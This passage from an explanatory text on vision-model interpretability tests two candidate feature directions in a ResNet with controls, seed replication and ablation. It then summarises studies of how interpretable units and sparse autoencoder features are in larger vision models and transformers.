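A search through many directions will find a good one by luck, so the analyst runs the same search for an aeroplane direction in the untrained network. Both A and B pass this first check.

The analyst then removes the 15% of images with the longest activation vectors, because about 11% of images can be dominant in a network of this kind. Direction A now performs barely better than the untrained network, so most of its apparent success came from a few extreme images. A plain blue square activates it more strongly than most photographs of aeroplanes do, so "blue background" is a better label.

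The analyst then trains four more networks from different seeds and looks in each for a combination of channels that predicts each direction on new images. Direction B has a match in all four networks. If it had appeared in only one, its label could still be right for the original network but would not describe ResNets of this shape in general.

Finally, the analyst ablates each direction at the output of a residual block, where no shortcut can bypass the change. Removing A eliminates two correct answers out of 500, which is within the range of the random changes. Removing B eliminates 38, while accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changes. Later layers therefore use B to recognise aeroplanes.

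Direction B passes every check, but it could still represent wings, or a light shape against the sky. Pasting aeroplanes onto other backgrounds and removing their wings would help distinguish these possibilities. The analyst should also repeat the checks at other checkpoints before claiming anything about how the feature developed.

### From small images to large models

The checks apply to networks of any size, but the expected results may not. For instance, dominant images and long tunnels are best documented in networks trained on small images.

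Some findings about single units do hold on larger images. Zimmermann and colleagues studied 835 models, all trained on ImageNet at some point, and found that input resolution had no apparent effect on interpretability. Ranadive and colleagues' ImageNet results agree with earlier evidence from smaller networks and images that most class-selective units are dispensable by the end of training.

Many large vision models are now transformers, in which a feature may respond to an image as a whole. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at the images that most activate such a feature can fail to explain it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead intervenes by activating one feature while a vision-language model processes a blank white image, then has the model describe the image.

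Colin and colleagues also tested six vision transformers in 2026, using sparse autoencoder features. Participants studied images that activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, and four general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Features that responded to small, well-defined areas were easier to understand. A model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict its interpretability. In a second task, participants described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, although its features were the ones people located least accurately in the first task.
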